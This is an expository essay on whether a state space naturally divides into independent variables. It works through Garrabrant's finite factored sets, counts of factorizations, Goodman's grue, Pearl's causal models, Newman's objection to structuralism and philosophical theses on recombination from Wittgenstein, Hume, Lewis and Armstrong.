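# Is the world a product of variables? Factoring the state space of the universe

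## States, variables and products

Models in statistics, physics, economics and artificial intelligence often describe a state of the world as a list of values, one for each of several independent variables. Does the world itself divide into such variables, or does the modeler choose them?

A model of a house might list the temperature of each room and the position of each window. If any combination of temperatures and window positions is possible, the set of possible states is a Cartesian product, which is the set of all lists that take one value from the range of each entry. *Product Spaces* (Betancourt, 2023) builds such a set by copying one set for each element of another. For example, copying a set of two symbols once for each symbol in a set of three gives six combinations. Each ordered list is called a tuple and identifies one element of the product.

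The form is convenient because thirty yes-or-no entries cover more than a billion states, and a modeller can alter, estimate or value each entry separately. But each of these conveniences requires a different assumption, and people who call variables "independent" often have only one in mind.

### States and variables

The state space is the set of all the ways the world, or the part under study, could be. As a bare set, it has only members, so no state is nearer to one state than to another, and none has a colour or a temperature attached.

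A variable is a question that has exactly one answer in each state. Mathematically, it is a partition, which divides the state space into groups so that each state belongs to exactly one group. States in the same group share an answer. Much of the vocabulary below comes from *Finite Factored Sets*, which uses "partition", "variable" and "question" interchangeably. It is the transcript of a talk by Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the alignment of advanced AI.

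Many readers will know a variable as a function that assigns a value to each state. Grouping together all the states that have the same value turns the function into a partition, as Ramana Kumar explains in the discussion under Garrabrant (2021), *Finite Factored Sets*, the version of the talk on the AI Alignment Forum. This removes only the names of the values, so temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit are the same partition and therefore the same variable. One can also start from the relation "has the same answer as", since partitions of a set correspond one to one with equivalence relations on it (*Ample sets in Cartesian products*, 2026). A partition with a single group is trivial because its question has the same answer in every state and so carries no information.

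### Factorizations

A collection of variables that turns the state space into a product is called a factorization, and its members are called factors. Most collections of variables are not factorizations. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) defines a factorization as a set of non-trivial partitions such that, however one group is chosen from each partition, exactly one state lies in all the chosen groups. A finite set together with one of its factorizations is called a finite factored set.

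"Exactly one" contains two requirements. Every combination of values must fit at least one state, so no combination is impossible. It must also fit at most one, so the variables together leave nothing about the state open. Now send each state to the tuple of groups that contain it. Different states go to different tuples, because no combination fits two states. No tuple is left over, because every combination fits some state. The result is a one-to-one match between states and tuples, and this is the exact sense in which a state space "is" a product. If S is the state space, b₁ to bₙ are the factors, and vertical bars count members, then

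|S| = |b₁| × |b₂| × … × |bₙ|.

In a factorization, each combination of values must fit at most one state. Garrabrant gives an example that fails this condition, with five states numbered 0 to 4. One variable separates {0, 1} from {2, 3, 4}, and another separates {0, 2, 4} from {1, 3}. All four combinations of values occur, but one of them fits both state 2 and state 4, so the two values do not always determine the state. Because five is prime, the only factorization of a five-state set is the trivial one, with a single variable that has five values.

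All groups within a factor have the same size. This claim appears without proof in MIRI's transcript, but it follows from the one-to-one match between states and combinations of factor values. For any value of a factor b, there is one state with that value for each combination of values of the other factors. The number of those combinations is the same for every value of b, so each group of b has |S| / |b| members.

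Hannan and Harding (2013), in *Automorphisms of decompositions*, studied the same objects earlier, with quantum logic in mind, and they add the converse: on a finite set, every partition into groups of equal size, except the trivial partition, is a factor in some factorization. Being a factor is therefore a weak condition, which a partition can meet even if the corresponding question would sound odd in English. They also give a quick test for whether a collection of partitions is a factorization: no two states may agree on all of the partitions, and the numbers of groups must multiply to the number of states.

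According to MIRI's transcript, one can begin with the states and look for factors, or begin with a list of variables and form the states as their combinations. Beginning with variables always gives a product, so the product form of such a model is no evidence about the world. Whether the world is a product of variables is a substantive question only if one begins with the states.

### An object with a colour and a mark

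Suppose an object is either blue or green and is marked either 0 or 1. Let C be its colour and D its mark. A third variable, G, is whether the colour and mark match, where blue matches 0 and green matches 1. Garrabrant calls a match "bleen" and a mismatch "grue", words that the philosopher Nelson Goodman coined for a related puzzle about induction.

| State | C (colour) | D (mark) | G (match) |
|---|---|---|---|
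| Blue object marked 0 | blue | 0 | bleen |
| Blue object marked 1 | blue | 1 | grue |
| Green object marked 0 | green | 0 | grue |
| Green object marked 1 | green | 1 | bleen |

This set of four states has four factorizations:

- the trivial one, a single variable with four values, whose question is simply "which state is it?"
- {C, D}
- {C, G}
- {D, G}

{C, G} meets the definition as well as {C, D} does, though it may look like a trick. The values blue and bleen pick out the blue object marked 0, blue and grue the blue object marked 1, green and grue the green object marked 0, and green and bleen the green object marked 1. Someone who started from C and G would regard the mark, D, as the derived variable and define it from C and G in the same way that G is defined from C and D. D would be 0 for "blue and bleen" or "green and grue" and 1 otherwise.

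There are no other factorizations, for a reason given in MIRI's transcript. The numbers of values must multiply to four, so a nontrivial factorization needs two variables with two values each. By the equal-size rule, each variable must split the four states into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, C, D and G, and any two of them form a factorization. Hannan and Harding count eight decompositions of a four-element set, but only because they treat C-then-D as different from D-then-C and allow a factor with one value. Without these two conventions, their eight reduce to the same four. Larger sets can have far more factorizations.

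In Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview by the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Garrabrant describes the factors as a preferred basis, a choice of which variables to treat as primitive. His example is the set of 32 strings of five bits. Most people would describe a string by its first bit, its second bit and so on, and would treat whether the first two bits match as derived from those. Choosing {C, D} likewise makes colour and mark primitive and G derived.

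### Full products and feasible sets

A list of variables often allows combinations that cannot occur. The states that can occur then form a feasible set, which is only part of the product. Garrabrant describes a game in which a player flips a coin, then rolls a six-sided die after heads or a ten-sided die after tails. Two sides of the coin and ten numbers make 20 combinations, but heads never occurs with a 7, 8, 9 or 10, so the game has 16 outcomes.

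The coin splits the sixteen outcomes into a group of six and a group of ten, so by the equal-size rule it cannot be a factor in any factorization of them. Since sixteen is not prime, the outcomes do have factorizations into two or more variables, but in each of these at least one variable has a group containing both heads and tails outcomes. Otherwise a group of heads outcomes from one variable and a group of tails outcomes from another would have no outcome in common, but in a factorization groups from different variables must overlap.

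*Non-Stochastic Information Theory* (2019) defines terms for this without using probabilities. The marginal range of a variable is the set of values it takes, and the joint range of two variables is the set of pairs that occur together, which is the feasible set. The joint range is the whole product exactly when the range of one variable does not depend on the other's value. In the game, the joint range has gaps because the number ranges from 1 to 10 after tails but only from 1 to 6 after heads. Betancourt observes that most subsets of a product are not themselves products, so some gaps are to be expected.

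Whether there is a gap depends partly on which variables are listed. The four states of the blue-or-green object fill the product of C and D, but only half of the product of C, D and G, which has eight combinations. A modeller can also close a gap by adding states. Garrabrant does this for the game by using three factors, the coin and both dice, which gives 2 × 6 × 10 = 120 states. Each state now includes the number that the die that wasn't rolled would have shown, although an observer can still distinguish only the original sixteen outcomes.

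### Four kinds of independence

Variables are logically independent when every combination of their values is possible. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) calls this "variation independence" and defines it for any functions on a set, without a probability measure. Any two of C, D and G are logically independent, but the three together are not, because colour and mark leave only one possible answer to G. *A Theory of Uncertainty Variables for State Estimation and Inference* (2019) proves more generally that the independence of every pair does not guarantee the independence of the whole collection. Since all three pairs are logically independent, logical independence gives no reason to prefer {C, D} to {C, G}.

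Two variables are causally independent if changing one leaves the other as it was. In Filan's interview, Garrabrant treats this as a step beyond the compatibility of values and connects it with factorization, because someone who thinks of states as tuples can imagine changing one entry and keeping the rest. But the result depends on which variables are the entries. Suppose the blue object marked 0 is turned green. If the entries are C and D, the mark stays the same and the result is a green object marked 0. If they are C and G, the match stays the same and the result is a green object marked 1. Painting an ordinary object would leave the mark at 0, but the list of four states doesn't include that information.

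Two variables are probabilistically independent under a given probability distribution when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other's values. *What is Stochastic Independence?* gives the equivalent condition that their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Suppose that 90 per cent of objects are blue and that 80 per cent of the objects of each colour carry a 0. Then C and D are independent, and a blue object marked 0 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. C and G are not independent, since the probability of a match is 0.8 among blue objects and 0.2 among green ones. So two variables can combine freely and still be informative about each other. If every value has positive probability, independent variables always combine freely, because the probability of each combination is a product of positive numbers.

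One variable can also be evidence about another without causing it. If a factory stamps 0 mostly on blue objects, an object's colour is evidence about its mark, but repainting the object doesn't change the mark.

In a person's ranking of the states, one variable is preferentially independent of the others when its values rank in the same order whatever fixed values the others have. Suppose a collector likes the blue object marked 0 best, then the blue object marked 1, then the green object marked 0, and the green object marked 1 least. She prefers blue to green at either mark and 0 to 1 in either colour, so C and D are each preferentially independent of the other. If we describe the same ranking in terms of C and G, G is not preferentially independent of C, because she prefers bleen among blue objects and grue among green ones.

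### Variable realism and variable non-realism

Variable realism is the view that the world itself privileges some variables. A realist can accept that C and G carry as much information as C and D but still hold that G is a worse way to divide up the object. Ordinary practice supports the realist. Painters change colours without first checking for marks, and a doctor who sorts symptoms into the wrong categories will probably reason badly about treatment, however much data they have.

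Garrabrant's phrase "variable non-realism" refers to the view, described in Filan's interview, that there is "nothing real about the variables beyond their information content". He contrasts it with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each variable is a node and arrows run to it from the variables it responds to. Such a graph could contain two nodes that are exact copies, X and X′, with an arrow to Y from only one of them. Garrabrant thinks it makes no sense to ask which copy Y responds to. On the forum, he adds that the choice of nodes matters to Pearl's method although nobody can observe which choice is right. His example is a familiar causal model of smoking, tar and cancer. A modeller could replace the amounts of tar and cancer with the total quantity of "bad stuff" in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. Together these carry the same information as the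 original pair, so this is a recoding, a new set of variables for the same states.

Garrabrant's claim is about when two variables count as the same, while realism is about whether some variables are objectively privileged over others. One could accept that a variable is nothing more than a partition and still hold that the partition by colour is objectively privileged over the partition by match. Garrabrant's framework also allows some variables to be more primitive than others, so his non-realism does not make all variables equal. The claim that the modeller's purposes alone determine which variables to use is stronger and needs a separate argument.

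The realist must name something beyond the set of states that determines the variables. Four unlabeled states can be split into pairs in three ways, and the set alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. She might point to parts of reality that combine freely, a pattern in the probabilities, the effects of interventions or physical law. A non-realist who rejects all of these still has to explain why some lists of variables work so much better than others.

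## Why a bare set of states does not choose its own variables

Four states can be factored into two variables in only three ways, but larger sets have far more factorizations. Each factorization describes every state completely and without redundancy, so people who think that the modeller chooses the variables can start their argument by counting the factorizations.

### How many factorizations a set has

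Suppose a set has n states and a modeller wants factors with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ values, where these numbers multiply to n. For two factors, the modeller can draw a table with n₁ rows and n₂ columns and write a different state in each cell. The rows divide the states into n₁ groups, the columns divide them into n₂ groups, and each row shares exactly one state with each column. This is a factorization, and every factorization with these two sizes can be made this way. With three factors the table becomes a block with layers, and the same reasoning works for any number of factors.

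There are n! ways to fill the cells, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1, but many of them give the same factorization. Putting the rows in a different order leaves the same states together in each row, so all n₁! orders of the rows count as one, and so do all n₂! orders of the columns. If two factors have equally many values, the rows and columns can also change places, because a factorization is a set of factors and has no first or second member. In general, m factors of equal size have m! orders, which again count as one. The number of factorizations with the given sizes is therefore

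n! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × nₖ! × m₁! × m₂! × …),

with one m for each group of factors of equal size. The total for a set is the sum of these numbers over all the ways of writing n as a product of numbers greater than 1. Garrabrant (2021), in *The number of factorizations of an n-element set*, gives an equivalent formula. This is his entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue that had no such sequence until he added it.

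| States | Factor sizes | Calculation | Factorizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4! / 4! | 1 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | 4! / (2! × 2! × 2!) | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6! / 6! | 1 |
| 6 | 2 × 3 | 6! / (2! × 3!) | 60 |
| 8 | 8 | 8! / 8! | 1 |
| 8 | 2 × 4 | 8! / (2! × 4!) | 840 |
| 8 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8! / (2! × 2! × 2! × 3!) | 840 |

The totals are 4, 61 and 1,681, matching the table in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. For six states, Garrabrant also derives the 60 more directly. There are ten ways to split six states into two groups of three, and for each split there are six ways to pair the members of one group with those of the other.

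Like the five-state set, any set with a prime number of states has only the trivial factorization, because the sizes of its factors must multiply to that prime. The number of factorizations therefore rises and falls as the set grows. For example, a set of sixteen states has 181,880,899,201 factorizations, while a set of seventeen has one.

These numbers are a reason to be suspicious of the bare statement that a state space is a product. The game with a coin and two dice has sixteen outcomes, so it has more than 181 billion non-trivial factorizations, but the coin is not a factor in any of them. If a modeller adds a seventeenth outcome, in which the coin lands on its edge and nobody rolls a die, all the non-trivial factorizations disappear, though it's hard to believe that the game has changed so deeply.

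Relabelling the states gives a stronger argument that the choice is arbitrary than a large count of factorizations does, since one item in a long list can still stand out. In the example of the four coloured and marked objects, swapping the green object marked 0 with the green object marked 1 leaves the partition by colour, C, unchanged but turns the partition by mark, D, into the partition by match, G. So any true statement about {C, D} that mentions only states and groups of states becomes a true statement about {C, G}. Some relabelling likewise turns any factorization into any other whose factors have the same sizes.

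A rule such as "use as many factors as possible" is based on a feature of the set, and for eight states it cuts the list of factorizations from 1,681 to 840. It can't narrow the list further, because relabelling the states can turn any of the 840 into any other. The only factorization that every relabelling leaves unchanged is the trivial one, which treats the whole state as a single variable and so doesn't help a modeller.

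### Basic and derived variables

Someone who starts from C and G has to define D in terms of them, so D is then as derived as G is for someone who starts from C and D. G is therefore not artificial just because its definition mentions colour and mark, though most people think so at first.

Goodman's riddle about induction has this form. Suppose that D, instead of recording a mark, is 0 if the object is observed before a certain future time t and 1 if it is not. G then becomes Goodman's variable, with the values grue and bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t. Bleen is the same with the colours reversed.

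Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t has not yet come, also grue. The evidence therefore contains as many instances of "all emeralds are green" as of "all emeralds are grue". But emeralds that nobody observes before t are green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t. For her it is "green" that mentions a time, so she would reject the objection that only "grue" does.

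Goodman's case shows, as the counting argument does not, that predictions can depend on the choice of variables. {C, D} and {C, G} are equivalent as descriptions of the four states, but someone who generalises from past cases will expect different things of the next emerald depending on which variable she uses. So a non-realist can't dismiss the choice of variables as a matter of notation.

Garrabrant's recoding of smoking, tar and cancer uses quantities instead of yes-or-no answers. If a patient has 6 units of tar and 2 units of cancer, the total amount of "bad stuff" is 8 and the ratio of tar to cancer is 3. Going the other way, cancer is the total divided by the ratio plus one, or 8 / (3 + 1) = 2, and tar is the remaining 6. As long as the amount of cancer is above zero, each pair of variables determines the other.

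In the usual causal story, smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar. If that is right, then among people with the same amount of tar, knowing who smokes doesn't help predict cancer. The new pair generally has no such pattern, since among people with the same total, smokers may well have a different ratio from non-smokers. A researcher who looks for causes in patterns of this kind could discover from the first list that tar stands between smoking and cancer, but miss it with the second, even though the patients and data are the same.

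### Factorization data

Garrabrant objects that Pearl's method takes its variables as given. The method starts with a list of variables and a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of their values. A researcher can often infer from these which variables come before which. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* calls this a deep advance but argues that people give the probabilities too much of the credit. The researcher also needs "data about how to factorize the world into variables", which must come from outside the method. In the slides for his MIRI talk, Garrabrant says the approach "is cheating" because much of the work is hidden in the phrase "given a collection of variables".

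The complaint seems right in substance. The joint distribution of tar and cancer determines the joint distribution of their total and ratio, and vice versa, so the statistics alone can't be the researcher's reason for using the first pair. But "cheating" seems too harsh a word for a method that explicitly starts from a list of variables. Researchers also usually have reasons for their lists, even if the reason is only that they have an instrument that measures tar and none that measures the total of tar and cancer.

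If we drop the list and use every variable that could be defined on the states, we get one for each partition, which makes 15 for four states and 4,140 for eight. Many of these variables determine one another. For example, colour and mark together determine the match, and colour and match together determine the mark. According to *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, the part of Pearl's theory that infers causes from statistics has no tools for variables related in this way, unless the researcher also has data from interventions. Garrabrant's method starts from the states and their probabilities and was designed to handle such relationships.

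He is using "factorize" loosely here, as he points out. The factors of a finite factored set must be probabilistically independent, and Pearl's variables usually aren't. Tar, for example, makes cancer more likely. Smoking, tar and cancer therefore divide up the situation, but they need not be a factorization in the strict sense.

### Copies of a variable

In Filan's interview, Garrabrant traces his disagreement with Pearl to something deeper than these technical limits, though he hesitates over how to put it. He first attributes it to variables that are functions of other variables, then says his "true crux" is variable non-realism. Later he adds that determinism is in one sense the crux and in another a distraction from it.

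Garrabrant wants to model agents who predict the results of their own actions. Filan gives the example of a Go player who imagines what will follow from a move and then makes it. If her prediction is a simplified version of what will happen, a causal graph seems to need arrows from the outcome to the prediction, from the prediction to the move, and from the move back to the outcome. Pearl's graphs do not allow such a loop. Garrabrant thinks many such loops come from treating a variable and a coarser copy of it as the same variable. He therefore wants a theory in which two variables can share information without one having to causally depend on the other.

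Exact copies are the extreme case. If a variable is a partition, it is hard to avoid Garrabrant's conclusion that it makes no sense to ask whether Y responds to X or to its copy X′.

But the question about copies can have an answer in practice. Suppose two calculators work out the same sum, and an accountant writes down the answer shown by the one on her desk. Garrabrant, who also uses a pair of calculators as an example, concedes that neither really determines the other, but says that they do relative to a high-level model. In a model where both always work, their answers are the same partition, so which one the accountant is reading can't be expressed in the model. If we add states in which one battery is flat, the two answers become different variables, and what she writes varies with only one of them.

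Garrabrant can accept all of this, because X and X′ are no longer copies in the larger model. A defender of Pearl can say that the arrow from one calculator was always about what would happen in the states that the smaller model left out. I think the example doesn't refute variable non-realism as a claim about a fixed set of states, but it does show how much depends on which states a modeller includes, a choice that a set of states doesn't settle either.

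### Newman's objection

Philosophers met a similar problem long before factored sets were introduced. Bertrand Russell published *The Analysis of Matter* in 1927. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, describe it as best known for marking his rejection of phenomenalism, the view that events nobody perceives are not real. Russell held that such events are real but that people can know only their structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later.

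Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains structure using the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though lines on paper are nothing like acquaintance. Structure in this sense covers only which pairs are related, not what the relation is.

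If we know only the structure of the unperceived world, we can say only that some relation gives it that structure. Newman's objection is that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. If we draw the structure as dots joined by lines, we can match the members with the dots in any order and call two members related whenever a line joins their dots. This defines a relation with the required structure. *Is Structure Not Enough* concludes that only the number of members is left to discover by experience.

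The objection also applies to factorizations, because each factor amounts to a relation between states, "has the same answer as". A state space can be written as a product of thirty yes-or-no variables exactly when it has 2³⁰ members, a little over a billion. A finite state space can be written as a product of at least two variables exactly when its number of states is composite. Under the standard axioms of set theory, every infinite state space can be written this way, because an infinite set has as many members as there are pairs of its members. So if the world counts as a product whenever suitable variables exist, whether it is one depends only on how many states it has.

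Newman considered two ways out. The first is to admit only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, which are defined only by listing the pairs they relate. He took four events, named them a, α, β and γ, and imagined a relation that connects a with each of the others and connects no other pairs. Defined by that list, the relation is fictitious. But "has a name from a different alphabet" connects exactly the same pairs, and it is a real relation, though a trivial one. The second way out is to admit only "important" relations. Newman thought that nobody could compare the importance of relations if they knew only which pairs those relations connect. Importance would then have to be among "the prime unanalysable qualities of the constituents of the world", which he found absurd.

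He was less sceptical than his argument may suggest. He thought that statements about structure are quite informative if they concern a definite relation that people already understand, and he proposed "causal proximity", roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other. Similarly, "the state space is the product of colour and mark" is far more informative than "the state space is the product of two variables", but only to someone who already knows what colour and mark are.

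### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis took the option that Newman had dismissed. From 1983 on, he argued that some properties are objectively more "natural" than others. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and being green is more natural than being grue. People who use the word this way think green would still have been more natural than grue if human interests had been very different, or if intelligent life had never existed.

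The perfectly natural properties are at the top of Lewis's scale, and together they are enough to describe the world completely. He looked to physics to discover them. Other properties are less natural the longer and more complicated their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. This gives the realist an answer to the argument from recoding. Suppose, for simplicity, that colour and mark are perfectly natural. A speaker who begins with colour and match can still define mark, and her definition is no longer than our definition of match. But the length of a definition measures naturalness only when the definition is in terms of perfectly natural properties, and hers uses match, which is not one of them.

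Lewis's view is about properties, while a variable is a partition, but the gap seems small. The encyclopedia suggests that a very natural "same as" relation might make the groups it creates natural too, even if no single group corresponds to a natural property. "Has the same colour as" would then make colour a natural variable, whether or not being blue is a natural property.

Lewis held that properties are identical if they necessarily belong to the same things, which is close to Garrabrant's claim that variables with the same information are the same variable. Even a perfectly natural property F is therefore the same property as "(F or G) and (F or not G)". So Lewis agrees with Goodman that being definable from other properties doesn't by itself count against a property. But Lewis thinks the ranking of properties is objective, while the non-realist thinks it is a choice.

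Lewis defends the ranking on the grounds that it explains why people are right to expect green emeralds and wrong to expect grue ones, and how words have definite meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* describes his view, many properties would fit a speaker's use of a word equally well in purely formal respects, and she refers to one of them because it is more natural than its rivals. This directly answers arguments like Newman's. Theodore Sider, a later defender, extends the idea beyond properties, so that one can also ask whether "and" or "or" is closer to the structure of reality.

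The strategy has weaknesses even for someone who likes it. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* distinguishes the properties that matter in metaphysics from those it is rational to use in induction, and it isn't obvious that a single ranking covers both. Sider raised a worry about everyday properties. If green and grue both have only infinitely long definitions in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, they are equally natural by Lewis's measure. Lewis also did not expect anyone to be able to list the perfectly natural properties before physics is finished, so a doctor who has to choose now between the variables tar and cancer and the variables total and ratio can't rely on such a list.

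Even a finished list of perfectly natural properties might not be a factorization. Lewis requires that these properties describe the world completely, so that no two states agree on all of them. A factorization also requires that every combination of values be possible, and completeness does not guarantee that the basic parts of reality combine so freely.

### Maps of the same territory

Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, report that some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted Lewis's way of talking, while others consider it a grave turn for the worse in metaphysics. The harshest critics say that anyone who accepts the ranking mistakes human concerns for features of the world.

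Goodman's argument answers Lewis in substance, though he made it twenty years before Lewis's paper. In a 1963 commentary on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Winther discusses in *Models and Maps*, Goodman compared a system of basic concepts to a map. Nobody faults a map for not reproducing the land. It has to be accurate and useful in the way its makers intended, and several maps can meet that standard. Goodman likewise allowed "alternative schemes" of basic concepts for the same experience. On this view, no set of variables, including colour and mark, is the only true one, just as no projection is the only true map of the Earth.

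Goodman thought people are right to project "green" because they have used it in so many past predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". This gives the non-realist some answer to why certain variables work better than others, though I don't find it very satisfying. It explains why English speakers prefer "green", but a community with an equally long history of predicting with "grue" would be equally justified in expecting blue emeralds after t, and at least one of the two communities would be wrong.

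The comparison with maps doesn't entirely favour Goodman either. Two world maps can differ in projection and scale and still both show that Chile borders Argentina, because mapmakers don't choose the border. A realist can likewise grant that there are many good descriptions of the world and still ask what they all have in common. For a bare set of states, factorizations of every shape have very little in common beyond the number of states. But the world may well have more structure than a bare set, just as a territory has borders.

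### Adding one relation to the set

Suppose the four coloured and marked objects have a neighbour relation that forms a ring: blue 0, blue 1, green 1, green 0, and back to blue 0. States on opposite sides of the ring are not neighbours. Of the two-variable factorizations, only {C, D} guarantees that changing one factor while holding the other fixed leads to a neighbour. With {C, G}, changing the colour while keeping the match leads from blue 0 to green 1, which are not neighbours, and {D, G} fails in the same way. So one relation among the states is enough to pick out colour and mark.

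Four states can form three different rings, and each ring favours a different factorization, so it is not enough to say that some ring exists. This is Newman's objection again on a small scale. The relation must be a specific one, and a realist has to give a reason to think that it belongs to the world and that the modeller didn't impose it.

The arguments from counting, relabelling and bare structure therefore prove that a set of states with nothing added has no privileged factorization except the trivial one. To conclude that the modeller's purposes decide the factorization, a non-realist also needs the premise that nothing in the world singles one out as the ring does. These arguments don't support that premise, because each starts from states stripped of everything except their number.

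## Whether reality has freely combinable parts

A realist about variables can start from the world's parts instead of its states. If reality has basic parts and every combination of them is possible, then a state is a list of what each part is like, and the state space is a product because of how the world is. Philosophers have long defended versions of this thesis, but most of these versions are slightly too weak to imply that the state space is a product.

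### Elementary propositions

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the thesis a very simple form in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). In it, the world consists of atomic facts, and an elementary proposition states that one such fact exists. The truth values of the elementary propositions determine those of all other propositions, just as the truth values of p and q determine that of "p or q".

Wittgenstein held that any combination of atomic facts can exist while the rest do not. *Logical Dependence and Independence in the Tractatus* explains that n elementary propositions can therefore be true or false in 2ⁿ ways, so three propositions give eight possible worlds.

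This makes each elementary proposition a factor with two values, true and false. The propositions are independent, so every combination of values fits at least one world. They also determine everything else, so no combination fits more than one world.

### Red and green

The propositions "this point is red" and "this point is green" can't both be true of the same point in someone's visual field at the same moment. If both were elementary, all four combinations of true and false would be possible. In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein assumed that colour statements were not elementary, and that a fuller analysis would show that the conflict was a logical contradiction.

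By 1929 Wittgenstein had changed his mind. In *Some Remarks on Logical Form*, he argued that no such analysis is possible for properties that come in degrees. Suppose we try to say that something has two degrees of brightness by joining two statements that each give it one degree. If the two statements are the same, the second adds nothing, and the thing still has one degree. If they refer to two different units of brightness, we could ask which of the two a thing with only one degree has, and he thought this question absurd. Statements of degree must therefore be atomic, and they exclude one another, as "it is eighty degrees outside" excludes "it is ninety degrees outside".

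Wittgenstein distinguished this exclusion from contradiction. If two propositions contradict each other, a truth table still has a row in which both are true, and it marks their conjunction false in that row. For the two colours, he removed the row altogether because it describes no possibility, just as a chair with room for one person can't seat two. Three rows remain, in which the point is red, green or neither. He wanted rules of notation that would stop anyone writing the missing row, but thought that nobody could state them before reaching the ultimate analysis of experience.

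Three states remain, and because three is prime, no two yes-or-no questions would make them a product. But we can replace the two questions with one, "What colour is this point?", whose answers are red, green and neither.

Caulton (2024), in *Hume's dictum as a guide to ontology*, answers the colour problem as follows. Suppose each of two objects has one of |F| values for one feature and one of |G| values for another, and all four values vary freely. Then there are |F|² × |G|² possibilities. With three colours and four degrees of brightness, there are 9 × 16 = 144. If we instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each colour and each degree of brightness for each object, the fourteen questions would have 16,384 combinations of answers, nearly all of them impossible. So colour exclusion rules out a product of yes-or-no variables but allows a product of variables with more values.

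### Where merging stops helping

Merging all the variables into one always gives a factorization, but a trivial one. Merging is informative only if it leaves several variables that combine freely.

Merging doesn't stop early for the order of events in time. Event a can come before event b, or b before a, but not both. One of four combinations is missing, as with red and green, and merging gives one variable for the pair, with the values "a first", "b first" and "neither". Adding a third event, c, gives three pairs and 27 combinations. But if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c. Only 19 of the 27 combinations obey this rule. Nineteen is also prime, so merging has to continue until one variable covers the order of all three events.

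A different choice of basic parts avoids the rule. If each event has a date and the dates vary freely, the order follows from the dates. Caulton recommends treating unexplained constraints as evidence against the chosen parts. He cites the philosopher Tim Maudlin on space. If the distances between points are basic, we need rules about which distances can occur together. For example, if point b is one metre from both a and c, a and c can't be five metres apart. Maudlin prefers to treat the lengths of paths through space as basic, because he thinks this requires no such rules.

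But the new parts may introduce too many states. Moving every event one day later changes all the dates but not the order. Someone who thinks time is nothing more than order will count the original and shifted dates as two descriptions of one state. On that view, the dates combine freely only because the description contains distinctions that the world lacks.

### Hume's dictum

The general thesis goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* he wrote that "There is no object, which implies the existence of any other", as long as we consider the objects in themselves. Caulton explains that by "objects" Hume meant something like events. For instance, someone could strike a dry match without a flame following. Philosophers now use "Hume's dictum" to mean the broader claim that there are no necessary connections between distinct things.

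Hume's sentence doesn't guarantee a product, because it covers only pairs of things. Suppose three things might exist, but the number that do must be even. None of them implies the existence of another, yet only four of the eight combinations are possible, as with colour, mark and match.

A product therefore needs a claim about whole combinations. Caulton takes the dictum to mean that every consistent combination of existing and non-existing things is possible, which is strong enough for a product of yes-or-no variables. These variables represent only which things exist, so if things can also differ in colour or position, those features must vary freely too.

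### Lewis's principle of recombination

David Lewis stated the idea as his principle of recombination, quoted in *Modal plenitude and rationalism* (2006): "patching together parts of different possible worlds yields another possible world". There are horses and there are horns, so there could be a unicorn. Lewis patches worlds together from duplicates, which have the same intrinsic properties as the originals.

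He added a proviso that there must be a spacetime of the right size and shape to hold everything. An argument by Peter Forrest and David Armstrong shows why size matters. *Possible Patterns* (Russell and Hawthorne 2017) retells it with marbles. Suppose that for any set of worlds, some larger world contains a separate copy of each. Apply this to the set of all worlds that contain at least one marble. The larger world has at least as many marbles as there are worlds in the set. But any subset of its marbles could be the red ones, and each subset gives a different possible world. A set always has more subsets than members (ten marbles have 1,024 subsets), so there are more worlds than marbles, which contradicts the first result.

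The argument doesn't work against Lewis himself, because he need not count two cases as separate worlds if they differ only in which marble is red. But Russell and Hawthorne use other arguments to show that natural versions of two ideas conflict. One is that every pattern of fundamental properties is possible, and the other is that copies of any possible things can exist together.

With the proviso, whether one thing fits can depend on what else is there. To get a product from Lewis's principle, we would have to fix a spacetime and divide it into non-overlapping places, each of which can hold anything on the same list of contents. If the contents of the places determine everything else, k places and c possible contents give cᵏ states. Lewis's principle includes none of these restrictions.

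Recombination doesn't supply the list of contents either. Lewis thought there might have been "alien" properties, which nothing in the actual world has and which can't be constructed from anything in it. *Modal plenitude and rationalism* points out that he had no way to specify them and could say only that if there are some such possibilities, recombination gives many more.

### Armstrong's spreadsheet

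In Armstrong's combinatorial theory of possibility, the possibilities are rearrangements of the properties and relations that things actually have. *Combinatorialism Revisited* (Armstrong 2004) pictures a simple world as a spreadsheet. Each column is a simple particular, each row is a simple property, and a tick shows that the particular has the property. The ticks and blanks in some cells never require or rule out a tick in another. Two particulars and two properties give four cells, which can be filled in sixteen ways.

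Armstrong's main argument is that simple properties differ only in being different properties. If so, nothing in a simple property F could make it exclude another, G, and require a third, H. Armstrong calls this argument persuasive but not conclusive. Someone could reply that excluding G is part of F's nature. He answers only that such properties would hardly be simple and that his own scheme is simpler.

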